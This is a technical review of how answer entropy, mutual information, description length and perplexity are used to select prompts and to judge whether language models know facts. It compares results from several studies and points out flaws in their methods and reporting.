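In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) studied how accuracy depends on the order of examples in few-shot prompts, which give a model a few solved examples before the new question. With four film reviews as examples, some orders let a model classify new reviews as positive or negative with over 85% accuracy, while others gave about 50%, no better than guessing. A good order for one model may be bad for another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. Most of the bad orders led to very unbalanced answers, much like the constant template.

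Global Entropy, the first of their two scores, measures this balance. If f(y) is the share of inputs for which y is the model's top answer, then

Global Entropy = −Σ f(y) log f(y)

Lu and colleagues' other score, Local Entropy, is the same as the average entropy. They choose the orders with the highest values on either score.

Sorensen and colleagues choose the template with the highest mutual information, which is marginal entropy minus average entropy. Marginal entropy resembles Global Entropy, but it is calculated from the average of the full answer distributions instead of from counts of top answers. If a model assigns 51% probability to answer A and 49% to answer B for every input, Global Entropy is 0 and marginal entropy is almost 1 bit.

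Wu and colleagues (2023) start from description length, the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the inputs and the model. This is the model's total log loss on those labels. The correct labels are unknown, so the method needs approximations, and Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, show that it comes down to picking the prompt with the lowest answer entropy:

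chosen prompt for input x = the t with the lowest H(Y | x, t)

Unlike the other methods, this one can choose a different prompt for every input.

Gonen and colleagues ignore the answers and score the wording. They fill a template with 1,000 inputs, compute the perplexity of each full prompt, and average the results:

prompt perplexity = (1/N) Σᵢ PPL(template filled with xᵢ)

They then choose the templates with the lowest values. Applied to the three templates above, the five scores give quite different results.

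| Score | Rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Global Entropy | Highest | Responsive, or a tie with evenly split, depending on how ties between A and B are broken |
| Local Entropy | Highest | Evenly split |
| Mutual information | Highest | Responsive |
| Description length | Lowest for each input | A tie between constant and responsive |
| Prompt perplexity | Lowest | Depends only on the wording |

### Whether average entropy should be high or low

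Lu and colleagues maximise Local Entropy. Sorensen and colleagues point out that this quantity is one of the two terms in their mutual information measure, and that they minimise it. Under Lu and colleagues' rule, the clauses that lowered BERT's entropy in the experiment by Linzbach and colleagues would count as a change for the worse.

Lu and colleagues favour high entropy because they reason that a model that is extremely sure about every input is probably not doing the task properly, and is at best poorly calibrated. Suppose that with one order of examples a model gives "positive" 99% probability for every review, and that with another it gives the right label 80% each time. The average entropies are 0.08 and 0.72 bits, so choosing the higher one selects the better order. If half the reviews are positive, mutual information selects the same order, with 0 bits for the first and 0.28 for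 the second. The two rules disagree about a third order that always leaves the model at 50%, which has the highest average entropy, 1 bit, but no mutual information. Choosing prompts by high average entropy therefore helps when most of the bad ones make the model confidently repeat one label, but does harm when most of them leave it evenly split.

Lu and colleagues tested entropy-based selection with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on eleven text classification datasets, usually with 24 orders of the same examples. To avoid needing more data, they had the model generate test inputs by continuing the list of examples. They discarded the labels it generated with them, measured entropy on the inputs, and kept the four orders that scored best. Global Entropy improved accuracy by 13% on average relative to using all the orders, and Local Entropy by 9.6%. The next table gives accuracy averaged over the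 eleven datasets for two of the models. The last column is for the four orders that did best on labelled data.

| Model | All orders | Local Entropy | Global Entropy | Best four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.8 billion parameters | 57.5% | 63.7% | 67.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 80.6% | 81.2% | 81.7% | 84.2% |

Both scores raised the small model's accuracy a lot and the large model's by about a point or less. Accuracy did not improve in every case, although Lu and colleagues call the improvement consistent across all tasks. On DBPedia, where the model sorts descriptions into 14 categories, Local Entropy lowered the accuracy of the 0.3-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 51.7% to 47.1%.

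### How well mutual information predicts accuracy

Sorensen and colleagues tested mutual information on eight datasets, with 20 hand-written templates and 500 inputs for each. Their eight models ranged from a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On the largest model, the template with the highest mutual information beat the average template on every dataset and was the best of the 20 on three. On average, it closed 90% of the gap between the average template's accuracy and the best one's.

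The result is much weaker for smaller models. When Sorensen and colleagues chose templates the same way for the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, they covered 64% of the distance, and for the 6.7-billion-parameter version only 11%. The correlation between a template's mutual information and its accuracy also varied by task.

| Dataset and task | GPT-3, 175 billion | GPT-3, 13 billion | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion |
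|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD: answer from a passage | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| ROCStories: missing word in a story | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| CommonsenseQA: five choices | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| IMDB: positive or negative review | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no question | 0.70 | 0.66 | −0.50 |
| COPA: more plausible of two options | 0.62 | 0.18 | −0.46 |
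| WiC: same or different word sense | 0.33 | −0.06 | −0.15 |

The correlations are high for every model on the three tasks where the answer can be any word. On these tasks, a bad template may lead the model to give the same useless word, such as "the", for every input, which would lower both mutual information and accuracy. All the negative correlations come from tasks with two options. On WiC, no template did significantly better than chance for any model, and the best reached 54%. Mutual information on this task was roughly 0.01 to 0.03 nats out of a possible 0.69, so the model's answer hardly depended on the input, and no method could gain much by choosing among the templates.

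For COPA and WiC, the good result on the largest model also depends on a single template each, as the next choice would have been much less accurate. Sorensen and colleagues suggest combining the answers from the five templates with the highest mutual information. On all but one dataset, this did at least as well as combining all 20.

Two unlabelled inputs were enough to choose a template with well above average accuracy by mutual information. With so few inputs, this method also beat choosing the template that was most accurate on the same inputs with labels, though using labels was often better when there were more inputs. A small model can also be used to choose the template. When Sorensen and colleagues chose templates with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and used them with the largest GPT-3, they got 69% of the way from the average template's accuracy to the best template's.

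Sorensen and colleagues tested only left-to-right models, even on ROCStories, which is a cloze task. They leave masked language models to future work, so these correlations don't show that mutual information would pick good templates for BERT.

### Why the data processing inequality doesn't favour any template

Sorensen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for maximising mutual information. A template f turns an input X into a prompt f(X). By the data processing inequality,

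I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

They interpret the left side as a lower bound on the right, so the template with the highest mutual information gives the tightest bound and preserves the most information between X and Y. Whether this works depends on what Y is.

In their calculation, Y is the model's own answer. The model receives only the prompt, so the original input can't carry any information about the answer that the prompt lacks. Therefore I(X; Y) ≤ I(f(X); Y), which is the same inequality in reverse, so the two sides must be equal. They are equal for every template, including the constant one, where both are 0. Changing the template also changes Y, so I(X; Y) is not a fixed limit that different templates can approach.

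If Y is the correct answer instead, the right side is the same for all templates. But the left side is then no longer what Sorensen and colleagues compute, because they don't use correct answers. The templates would also tie again, because each one normally includes the whole input in the prompt, so no information is lost.

Their other argument, about calibration, is better. They estimate that GPT-3 was trained on its text about 1.6 times over on average, and cite work suggesting that networks trained so briefly tend to be well calibrated, which makes their confident answers more likely to be right. However, if the model were fully calibrated under every template, its average answer distribution would match the true frequencies of the answers. Marginal entropy would then be the same for all templates, and choosing the highest mutual information would mean choosing the lowest average entropy.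 The marginal term can change the ranking only when calibration fails, as with the constant template, which would be calibrated only if A were always right.

### What prompt perplexity predicts

Gonen and colleagues tested perplexity with about 100 or more prompts per task, most of them automatic paraphrases of hand-written ones. They used three sizes of OPT and the 176-billion-parameter Bloom. If familiar wording helps, perplexity and performance should be negatively correlated. For the largest OPT, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77 on AG News, where the model sorts news stories by topic, and −0.51 on DBpedia. It was slightly positive for film reviews (0.14) and offensive tweet detection (0.18).

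The results for translating single words look more consistent, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.48 in all nine languages tested with the largest OPT model. But much of this comes from quotation marks, because prompts that put the words in them had both lower perplexity and better results. Among these prompts alone, the correlations were weaker, from −0.28 to −0.38.

Choosing the three prompts with the lowest perplexity beat the average hand-written prompt by 1.8 percentage points for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom, averaged over seven classification tasks. Much of the gain comes from one news dataset, Newspop, where each model gained about ten points. Over the other six tasks, the average gain is 0.3 points for OPT and 1.0 for Bloom. On AG News, the same method lowered Bloom's accuracy by 12.5 points.

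### All the scores on the same prompts

These studies used different tasks, prompts and models, so their gains can't be compared directly. Yang and colleagues compared the methods on 13 datasets with 100 prompts each, some written by hand and some generated by GPT-3.5. They tested ten models with 1.3 to 66 billion parameters, but mainly report results for the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model because the others behaved similarly. They measure performance by the macro F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight, and express it as a percentage of the best prompt's score.

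No method was best on every dataset. Global Entropy did best overall among the existing methods, at 87.79%. Local Entropy and perplexity did not come first on any dataset, and the prompts they selected did no better on average than the average prompt.

Yang and colleagues suspect that the format of the prompts explains their result for perplexity. Gonen and colleagues always put the input first and the question after it, while Yang and colleagues let the input appear anywhere. The poor result for Local Entropy is harder to reconcile with the 9.6% gain that Lu and colleagues found by ranking orders of examples. Yang and colleagues ranked templates without examples, but they say the overall trend was similar when they also tried orders of examples. It may matter more that Lu and colleagues measured entropy on inputs the model had written and kept the top four orders instead of one.

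Global Entropy and description length did best on datasets with balanced labels, and mutual information did best on those with unbalanced labels. Global Entropy is highest when the model picks every answer equally often, so it can score a worse template higher when labels are unbalanced. If A is right for 90 of 100 inputs, a perfect template has a Global Entropy of 0.47 bits. A template that leads the model to answer A 50 times and B 50 times scores 1 bit, the maximum, although at most 60 of its answers can be right.

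Mutual information has the same fault in this example if the model is certain of every answer, because the average entropy is then 0 and only the balance of answers affects the score. It may do better in practice because a template that produces many wrong answers often leaves the model less sure, which raises the average entropy. The unbalanced datasets in this comparison were also only mildly unbalanced. In the one on irony in tweets, 60% of the labels were the same, which lowers a perfect template's Global Entropy by 0.03 bits. Imbalance is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the difference between the methods. Yang and colleagues left out datasets with a very dominant label, because a method that always picks constant templates would have looked good on them.

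They then combined the methods. For each input x, their best combination chooses the template t with the highest value of

Global Entropy(t) − H(Y | x, t)

This has the same structure as mutual information, but it counts top answers in the first term and chooses a separate template for each input. It also uses every token of an answer, while Sorensen and colleagues use only the first. Together, these changes raised performance from 87.79% to 94.98% of the best prompt's performance. But when Yang and colleagues repeated the test on random halves of the prompts, methods that choose a template for each input gave unstable results.

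### Correcting biased answers before scoring them

A template can favour one answer and still respond to the input. Suppose a model gives "positive" 90% for a good film review and 70% for a bad one. Its top answer is the same for both, but the difference shows that the review has an effect. Several methods bring this out by dividing each probability by the probability the answer would have anyway. (This is sometimes called calibration, although it doesn't guarantee that answers given 70% are right 70% of the time.)

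Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, estimates that baseline from inputs without content, such as "N/A" or an empty string. On 7 of the 13 datasets, it made more than half of Yang and colleagues' prompts perform worse. A related method that uses a single neutral input had similar problems. Zhao and colleagues had reported improvements, but mainly for prompts with solved examples.

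Yang and colleagues replaced the artificial inputs with the real ones. Their Calibration by Marginalization divides by the model's average probability for the answer over all N inputs:

corrected score(y, x) = p(y | x) / ((1/N) Σᵢ p(y | xᵢ))

For the two film reviews, the averages are 0.8 for "positive" and 0.2 for "negative". The good review gets corrected scores of 1.125 and 0.5, and the bad one gets 0.875 and 1.5, so both are classified correctly. The correction needs no extra runs of the model, because choosing a prompt already requires these probabilities. It improved more than half of the prompts on every dataset, and nearly all of the prompts on seven datasets.

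With the correction applied to both the answers and the choice of prompt, mutual information over all tokens reached 96.85% of the best prompt's score. The correction had also improved the best prompt, and the figure is 99.44% relative to the best uncorrected prompt. Choosing the prompt with the lowest average entropy did about as well as mutual information. It could not be expected to do so without the correction, because a constant template that gives A 99% for both inputs has the same average entropy, 0.08 bits, as a responsive template that gives each right answer 99%. For the constant template, the corrected scores for A and B are all 1, which softmax turns into even odds, raising the average entropy to 1 bit. For the responsive template, the corrected scores are 1.98 and 0.02, which softmax turns into 88% and 12%, so its average entropy is lower, at 0.54 bits.

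The correction can also cause errors when labels are unbalanced. If 90% of reviews are positive and the model's average reflects this, a review with an 85% chance of being positive gets corrected scores of 0.94 for "positive" and 1.5 for "negative". The corrected answer is "negative", although "positive" is much more likely. Yang and colleagues report that the correction, mutual information and Global Entropy all have limitations on some datasets with extreme imbalance.

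Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, measured the baseline in a third way, and their result helps to explain when high entropy is good. They used labelled data to search for short texts that improve the accuracy of a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. They then gave the model each text with a neutral sentence, such as "This is a movie review", in place of a real input. Texts that produced higher entropy over the labels tended to have higher accuracy. The paper's text gives rank correlations of 0.61 for film reviews, 0.75 for product reviews and 0.43 for news, but the caption of its plot gives 0.42, 0.76 and 0.57. Some effective texts for film reviews were negative in tone. Adding "disappointing" raised accuracy from 66.5% to 84.4%, probably by offsetting the model's preference for "positive".

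A neutral sentence contains no evidence for either label, so an unbiased model should be undecided and its answers should have high entropy. Given a real review, it should be fairly sure. Based partly on these findings, Shi and colleagues built a search that uses no labels to find text that is related to the topic and leads the model to give balanced answers to the neutral sentence. The search beat a strong existing method by an average of seven percentage points over the three tasks.

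### Tests on newer models

All these results come from models released between 2019 and 2022. Few studies test the same scores on newer models, and none of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here repeats the comparison by Yang and colleagues. Two studies use the scores of Lu and colleagues as baselines but describe them differently from the original paper. *OptiSeq* (2025), which tests Llama 3, Granite and Mixtral models, describes Local Entropy as choosing the order with the median entropy. *PLR* (2026), which includes tests on Qwen2.5-7B, describes it as favouring the order with the lowest entropy on any single input. *PLR* also describes Global Entropy as favouring low average entropy, whereas the original Local Entropy favours high average entropy. If the experiments followed these descriptions, they didn't test the scores that Lu and colleagues proposed.

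Chen, Ju and Qi (2026), in *How Confident Is the First Token?*, use entropy to choose the solved examples in a prompt for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They object that plain entropy treats all answers alike, although a model may be sure of a common label just because it is common. Their score combines the entropy H of the first answer token with the frequency P of the label:

score = log₁₀(H × (1 − P)² + 10⁻⁸)

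The method keeps the examples with the lowest scores among those that the model labels correctly. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 73.8% accuracy over six datasets with these examples, compared with 72.1% with random ones. The method needs labels both to check the answers and to compute P, so this result doesn't show that entropy can select prompts without them. The formula also seems to work against one of its stated aims, which is to avoid choosing too many examples with common labels. It multiplies an example's entropy by 0.25 if its label has a frequency of 50%, and by 0.81 if the frequency is 10%. At equal entropy, examples with the more common label therefore get lower scores and are chosen first.

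Some recent methods that work without labels compare outputs instead of measuring entropy. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) describes an existing method that runs two prompts on the same questions, has a language model judge both sets of outputs, and keeps the prompt with more votes. *UPA* (2026) also searches for prompts through comparisons, but chooses the final prompt in a separate step because the comparisons don't always produce a consistent ranking. Judging outputs works even with commercial models whose providers don't disclose answer probabilities, which are needed to calculate the scores that Yang and colleagues compared.

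The problem of the constant template also arises when a model labels a whole dataset. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model do this without human answers, by looking for labels that the model can predict well from one another. Labels are very easy to predict if they are all the same, so the method also checks whether they are logically consistent. For example, the claims that response A is better than response B and that B is better than A can't both be labelled true.

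Two studies of models in training relate properties of questions to how well the models answer them, but neither compares templates. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 models did better on questions with low perplexity, and had lower entropy on them. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured a model's entropy on the text of mathematics problems and found that it had almost no relation to the share of correct answers, with an average rank correlation of 0.07.

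The order of examples in a prompt still matters in newer models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-5 nano and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged about 2.0 percentage points when they reordered the same examples and 2.3 when they replaced the examples. For GPT-5 nano, the order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. To find good orders, they measured accuracy on labelled questions. Trying 128 orders on 1,000 such questions gave 99% of the best order's accuracy on classification tasks, and the results stopped improving after about 250 questions. Without labels, a researcher would have to detect differences of about two points from the answer distributions alone, and none of these studies has shown that entropy can do that on a recent model.

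## Whether low entropy shows that a model knows a fact

Researchers also use answer entropy to judge models, taking a low value as a sign that the model knows the fact. They argue that P@1 is not enough because it measures only whether the correct answer ranks first. Suppose one model completes "Paris is the capital of [MASK]" with a probability of 0.98 for France and 0.02 for Texas, while another gives France 0.02 and 98 other places 0.01 each. Both models get full credit under P@1, although the second is close to a pure guess. Entropy distinguishes them, at 0.14 bits for the first model and 6.62 bits for the second.

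Pezeshkpour (2023), in *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, bases a measure of knowledge on this argument. Because a model can know a fact more or less well, Pezeshkpour measures how much its answer distribution changes when the model is given the fact. If the model already knew it, the distribution should hardly change.

### Entropy before and after supplying the fact

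The method computes the answer entropy over the whole vocabulary, supplies the fact f, and computes the entropy again:

entropy score = H(prompt) − H(prompt | f supplied)

A score near zero counts as knowledge. A second score uses KL divergence, with P for the answer distribution before the fact and Q for the one after it:

KL score = KL(P‖Q)

The paper's formula for the divergence has a stray minus sign, which would make every score negative or zero. The researcher can supply the fact in the prompt, as in "Barack Obama is married to Michelle Obama. Barack Obama is married to [MASK]", or by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on that fact. Fine-tuning is expensive, and outsiders often can't do it with commercial models.

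For models such as GPT-3, outsiders may also see the probabilities of only the k most likely tokens. Pezeshkpour merges the top k tokens from before and after the model is given the fact, and adds one extra token to stand for all others. Each distribution's missing probability is then split equally among the tokens without a known value. Suppose k is 2, and the model gives France 0.5 and Texas 0.3 before the fact, then France 0.9 and Italy 0.05 after it. The merged list has France, Texas, Italy and the extra token. Italy and the extra token get 0.1 each before the fact, and Texas and the extra token get 0.025 each after it. The entropy falls from 1.69 to 0.62 bits, and the KL score is 0.95 bits.

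The approximation works badly for flat distributions. If the top two answers before the fact had probabilities of only 0.3 and 0.1, Italy would get 0.3, although its actual probability must have been at most 0.1. Treating thousands of unseen words as one answer also understates the entropy, most of all where the model is least certain.

### The synthetic test and its stand-in for knowledge

Nobody has an independent record of how well a model knows each fact, so Pezeshkpour created differences in knowledge by fine-tuning. The experiment used BERT and T5, a model that also learned by filling gaps in text. Pezeshkpour took LAMA facts that the models ranked poorly and removed different numbers of words from the sentences that expressed them. For marriages, the training sentences were, from most complete to least, "John is married to Niki", "Mark married to Emma", "Liam to Ava", "William Sophia"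 and "Noah". After fine-tuning, the models received the full sentences with a blank to fill. A score was right about a pair of facts if it indicated more knowledge of the one whose training sentence had kept more words.

| Score | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the correct answer | 51.6% | 30.9% |
| Entropy score | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| KL score | 74.5% | 67.8% |

Picking at random would be right about half the time, so rank did about as well as chance for BERT and worse than chance for T5. Ties may explain the low figure, since two facts can easily have the same rank, and rank then can't be used to tell which is better known. The two new scores did much better, and the difference between them was small.

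However, this test uses the completeness of a training sentence as a proxy for knowledge. It measures how clearly the model was shown the right answer, but doesn't cover models that have learned a wrong answer well. An entropy score can therefore pass the test and still fail to detect confident errors.

### When the model is sure of a wrong answer

The next table shows the two scores for five models with only two candidate answers, France and Texas. The supplied fact is always that Paris is the capital of France.

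| Model | France, Texas before | France, Texas after | Entropy score | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of France | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Undecided | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.86 | 1.84 |
| Sure of Texas, then of France | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0 | 5.39 |
| Sure of Texas, then undecided | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sure of Texas throughout | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.02, 0.98 | 0 | 0 |

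The models in the first and third rows know the fact equally well according to the entropy score, because both have almost no entropy before or after. Pezeshkpour acknowledges that entropy does not depend on which answer has which probability, and introduces the KL score for this reason. The KL score is highest for the third model. The same contrast between an entropy difference and a KL divergence arises whenever beliefs reverse.

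Both scores fail in the last row, where the model ignores the supplied fact. Its answer distribution doesn't change, so it looks as if it already knew the fact. This could happen in practice, since *Task Matters* found that models are more likely to ignore a passage if it contradicts their training in an implausible way. A researcher can catch such cases by checking that the supplied answer is the model's most probable answer once it has been given the fact.

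The KL score also depends on the researcher supplying the right answer, since a false hint can produce as large a KL divergence as a true one. Researchers can use the method to audit a list of facts they already trust, but not to determine whether a model's answer to a new question is right.

### Copying from the prompt

When the fact stands in the prompt, the model can simply copy the answer. Suppose it always copies almost perfectly and gives the right answer a probability of 1 − ε afterwards, with ε very small. The entropy afterwards is then close to zero for every fact, so the entropy score is just the original answer entropy, and supplying the fact has added nothing. If the k − 1 wrong answers share ε equally, and p is the probability of the right answer before the fact, then

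KL score ≈ (1 − p) × log₂((k − 1)/ε) − H(P)

As ε shrinks, the first term dominates, and the score mostly reflects how much probability the model originally assigned to wrong answers. A researcher who has the right answer could calculate that probability directly from the first distribution.

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found that context helps the larger BERT mainly by revealing the answer. The researchers placed sentences such as "Jobs lives in California" before "Jobs was born in [MASK]". Accuracy improved mostly when the added text contained the answer. It also improved when they masked the answer in that text, as long as BERT could work out the missing word from what remained. Removing the answer from a supplied passage therefore doesn't rule out copying.

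Supplying a fact through fine-tuning keeps the model from copying it from the prompt. Pezeshkpour found that, for BERT and T5, the scores from fine-tuning correlated strongly with those from putting the fact in the prompt. Most mismatches involved places or languages, such as a country's capital or official language.

Pezeshkpour also applied the KL score to facts about well-known people and things. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, described each person or thing in a paragraph, and a classifier sorted the facts into those that the paragraph stated correctly, left out or got wrong. If the score tracks knowledge, it should be higher for facts that InstructGPT got wrong than for facts it stated correctly. This was true for places of birth (2.50 against 1.34) but not for countries of citizenship (0.58 against 2.00).

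### Answers that come from the template

A template can make one answer likely whatever the subject is. Cao and colleagues tested this by hiding the subject as well as the answer, as in "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", so that the distribution at the second blank depended only on the wording. Its correlation with BERT's answers to full prompts was above 0.6 for more than half of the relations. This held for templates written by hand, templates that Jiang and colleagues mined from text, and templates that Shin and colleagues found by computer search. Cao and colleagues describe BERT's method as "guided guessing", in which the template largely determines the answer and the subject has only a moderate effect.

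They also built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations as the Wikidata part of LAMA. Within each relation, every answer is correct equally often, so guessing a common answer doesn't improve accuracy.

| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of facts covered by the five most frequent correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Share of prompts covered by BERT's five most frequent answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
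| P@1 | 30.4% | 16.5% |

BERT kept giving the same few answers even though the correct answers had become far more varied. Some of the drop in P@1 may come from obscure facts, which are probably more common in a dataset that gives rare answers equal weight. But failing to learn those facts didn't make BERT's top answers more varied.

The method of Cao and colleagues, who didn't measure answer entropy, suggests comparing a model's answers with those it gives when the template has no subject. Suppose a birthplace template without a subject gives Paris a probability of 0.8 and London 0.2. Adding one person's name leaves these probabilities unchanged, and adding another's reverses them. The answer entropy is 0.72 bits for both people. The KL divergence from the distribution without a subject is 0 for the first person and 1.2 bits for the second, so only the second answer reflects the name. If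 the model knew that the first person was born in Paris, the name should have raised the probability of Paris above 0.8. Contextual calibration uses a similar baseline to correct a model's answers.

Solved examples can also make a model appear to know a fact. When Cao and colleagues put examples such as "Obama was born in Hawaii" before the prompt, BERT became better at recognising the type of answer, but the rank of the correct answer within that type changed more or less at random. Entropy over the whole vocabulary could therefore fall without BERT getting better at picking the right answer from others of the same type, as it could with an added clause like "which is a country".

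### Better prompts and the answers in the test set

Jiang et al. and Shin et al. raised BERT's score by finding better templates. Cao et al. dispute the natural conclusion that BERT knew more facts than the hand-written templates had revealed. For each kind of template, they measured the KL divergence between BERT's prediction without a subject and the distribution of correct answers in LAMA.

| Templates | P@1 | KL divergence |
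|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 30.4% | 12.27 |
| Mined from text | 39.5% | 10.40 |
| Found by computer search | 40.4% | 10.27 |

Templates scored higher when BERT's answer distribution without a subject was closer to the distribution of answers in the test set. In the clearest example, which concerns where people worked, replacing "[X] used to work in [MASK]" with "[X] was born in [MASK]" raised P@1 from 11.0% to 40.3%, although the second template is about a different fact. The KL divergence between the two distributions fell from 19.07 to 2.21.

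Some of these gains come from more than fitting to the test set. The template "[X] is [MASK] citizen" scored 0%, while "[X] returned to [MASK]" scored 43.6%. The first template needs an adjective, but LAMA counts only the name of the country as correct. For a Norwegian, BERT answered "Danish", which is wrong about the country but fits the sentence better than "Norway" would. Part of the gain may therefore come from using a template that fits the right type of word, and the KL divergence doesn't distinguish this from a chance match with common answers.

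Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, separated what a prompt learns from what BERT already contains. Their method, OptiPrompt, places a few vectors, rather than words, around the subject and the blank. Without changing BERT, it adjusts these vectors on 800 training facts for each relation to maximize the probability BERT gives the correct answers. This raised the smaller BERT's P@1 to 48.6%, compared with 42.2% for the prompts of Shin and colleagues and 31.1% for hand-written ones.

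None of the training facts appear in the test, but they still help predict the test answers, even without a language model. A classifier that always gives the most common answer in the training facts scores 17.3%, and one that also uses the words in the subject's name scores 24.6%. The second classifier learns, for example, that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA.

To see whether prompts exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues ran two controls. In the first they replaced all of BERT's parameters with random numbers, and in the second they replaced only the vectors that represent the input words. A network with random parameters contains no facts, so any correct answer must come from the prompt. OptiPrompt still produced some correct answers in both controls, while the method of Shin and colleagues did so only in the second.

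The researchers then divided LAMA into 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. A fact was easy if the name-based classifier or a randomised BERT could predict it after training on the same data.

| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| Shin and colleagues | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Shin and colleagues' prompts gained 26.7 points over hand-written templates on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on the hard facts, which is better evidence that it draws on something BERT had learned. This isn't proof, because a stronger classifier might predict some of the hard facts too.

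To query the positions that people have held, one of the searched prompts puts "explorers voting municipal → consecrated" between the name and the blank, and BERT predicts "bishop" for every person in LAMA. Such a prompt resembles the constant template, which average entropy alone can't detect.

A fully calibrated model can also have low entropy without knowing the fact. In LAMA's questions about continents, 72% of the correct answers are Antarctica. If the other six continents were equally common, a model that used these frequencies as its answer probabilities for every place would be fully calibrated, with an entropy of 1.58 bits and a P@1 of 72%, while knowing nothing about any particular place.

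### Templates compared with natural sentences

If templates cause much of the trouble, natural sentences might show more accurately what a model knows. Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, tested 16 masked models, including several trained on medical text, on four datasets with templates and six with natural sentences. Two parts of LAMA, Google-RE and T-REx, come in both forms. A template prompt might read "Tan Jiexi (born [MASK])", while the natural sentence is "Tan Jiexi (born December 2, [MASK] in Shenzhen, China), is a Chinese singer-songwriter".

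On Google-RE, average accuracy was 2.5% with templates and 9.4% with natural sentences. On T-REx, it was 11% and 21%. The larger BERT had the largest gap on T-REx. It scored 30% with templates, and its score with natural sentences was 72% in the paper's text but 56% in its table. Natural sentences are an imperfect test of memory because they contain extra clues and come from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text.

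The models also repeated answers more often with templates. On Google-RE, the models that repeated answers least often were the most accurate in both forms of the test. This fits the finding that a template can determine the answer.

Shaier and colleagues also measured how perplexity relates to accuracy, using a version for masked models based on the pseudo-log-likelihood. They treat it as a measure of the models' certainty, although it concerns the whole sentence and not the answer distribution. They report that lower perplexity went with higher accuracy for natural sentences. For templates, higher perplexity went with higher accuracy, which they interpret as a sign that models do better as they become less certain.

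The evidence for this is weak. The correlation is 0.83 for templates (p = 0.16) and 0.60 for natural sentences (p = 0.20), so neither is statistically significant, and the second has the wrong sign for the result the paper describes. Averages for each dataset in the paper's tables give 0.84 and −0.61, which suggests that the second correlation is missing a minus sign and that the correlations compare datasets, four for templates and six for natural sentences. They would then be little evidence of whether a less certain model does better. Within both Google-RE and T-REx, the three models with the lowest perplexity on the templates were also the three most accurate. These were BERT in two sizes and DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT.

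### Confident errors in newer models

Models that write free text also give wrong answers with high certainty, sometimes to questions they can answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in versions of Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with 7 to 27 billion parameters. It took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ) and applied three tests.

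1. The model knows the answer. It has to answer correctly six times, once with its most likely answer and five times with random sampling.
2. It gets the question wrong in a slightly different setting. One setting opens with a child asking for help with a school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, who are taking a test.
3. It is certain of the wrong answer. The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by that token's lead over the runner-up, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

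Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known questions were above the cutoff. For Mistral in the child setting, about 20% of these errors had a probability above 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more, which fits other evidence that later training can make models overconfident. The larger Gemma model was at least as certain of its errors as the smaller one.

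The confident errors also recurred. For Mistral on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by probability, the confident errors from the two settings overlapped by 28%. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 5%, so random noise would not explain the overlap.

These rates are shares of errors, and they would change with a different cutoff. Part of the effect may come from the model playing a role. The second setting has deliberate spelling mistakes, presents Bob as the weaker student and has him answer the questions, so a wrong answer may be a reasonable continuation of the story. The child setting doesn't have this problem. However, the researchers deliberately left out cases in which a model has learned a wrong answer and gives it every time, so the rates don't cover all confident errors.

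*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), sorts errors by whether the model knows the relevant fact and whether it is certain of its answer. The researchers checked the first distinction by steering, which means changing a model's internal activations to push it toward correct answers. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors on facts the models seemed to know, and less than 8% of the errors on facts they didn't. The rate of errors made with certainty on facts the models seemed to know ranged from 9% to 43%.

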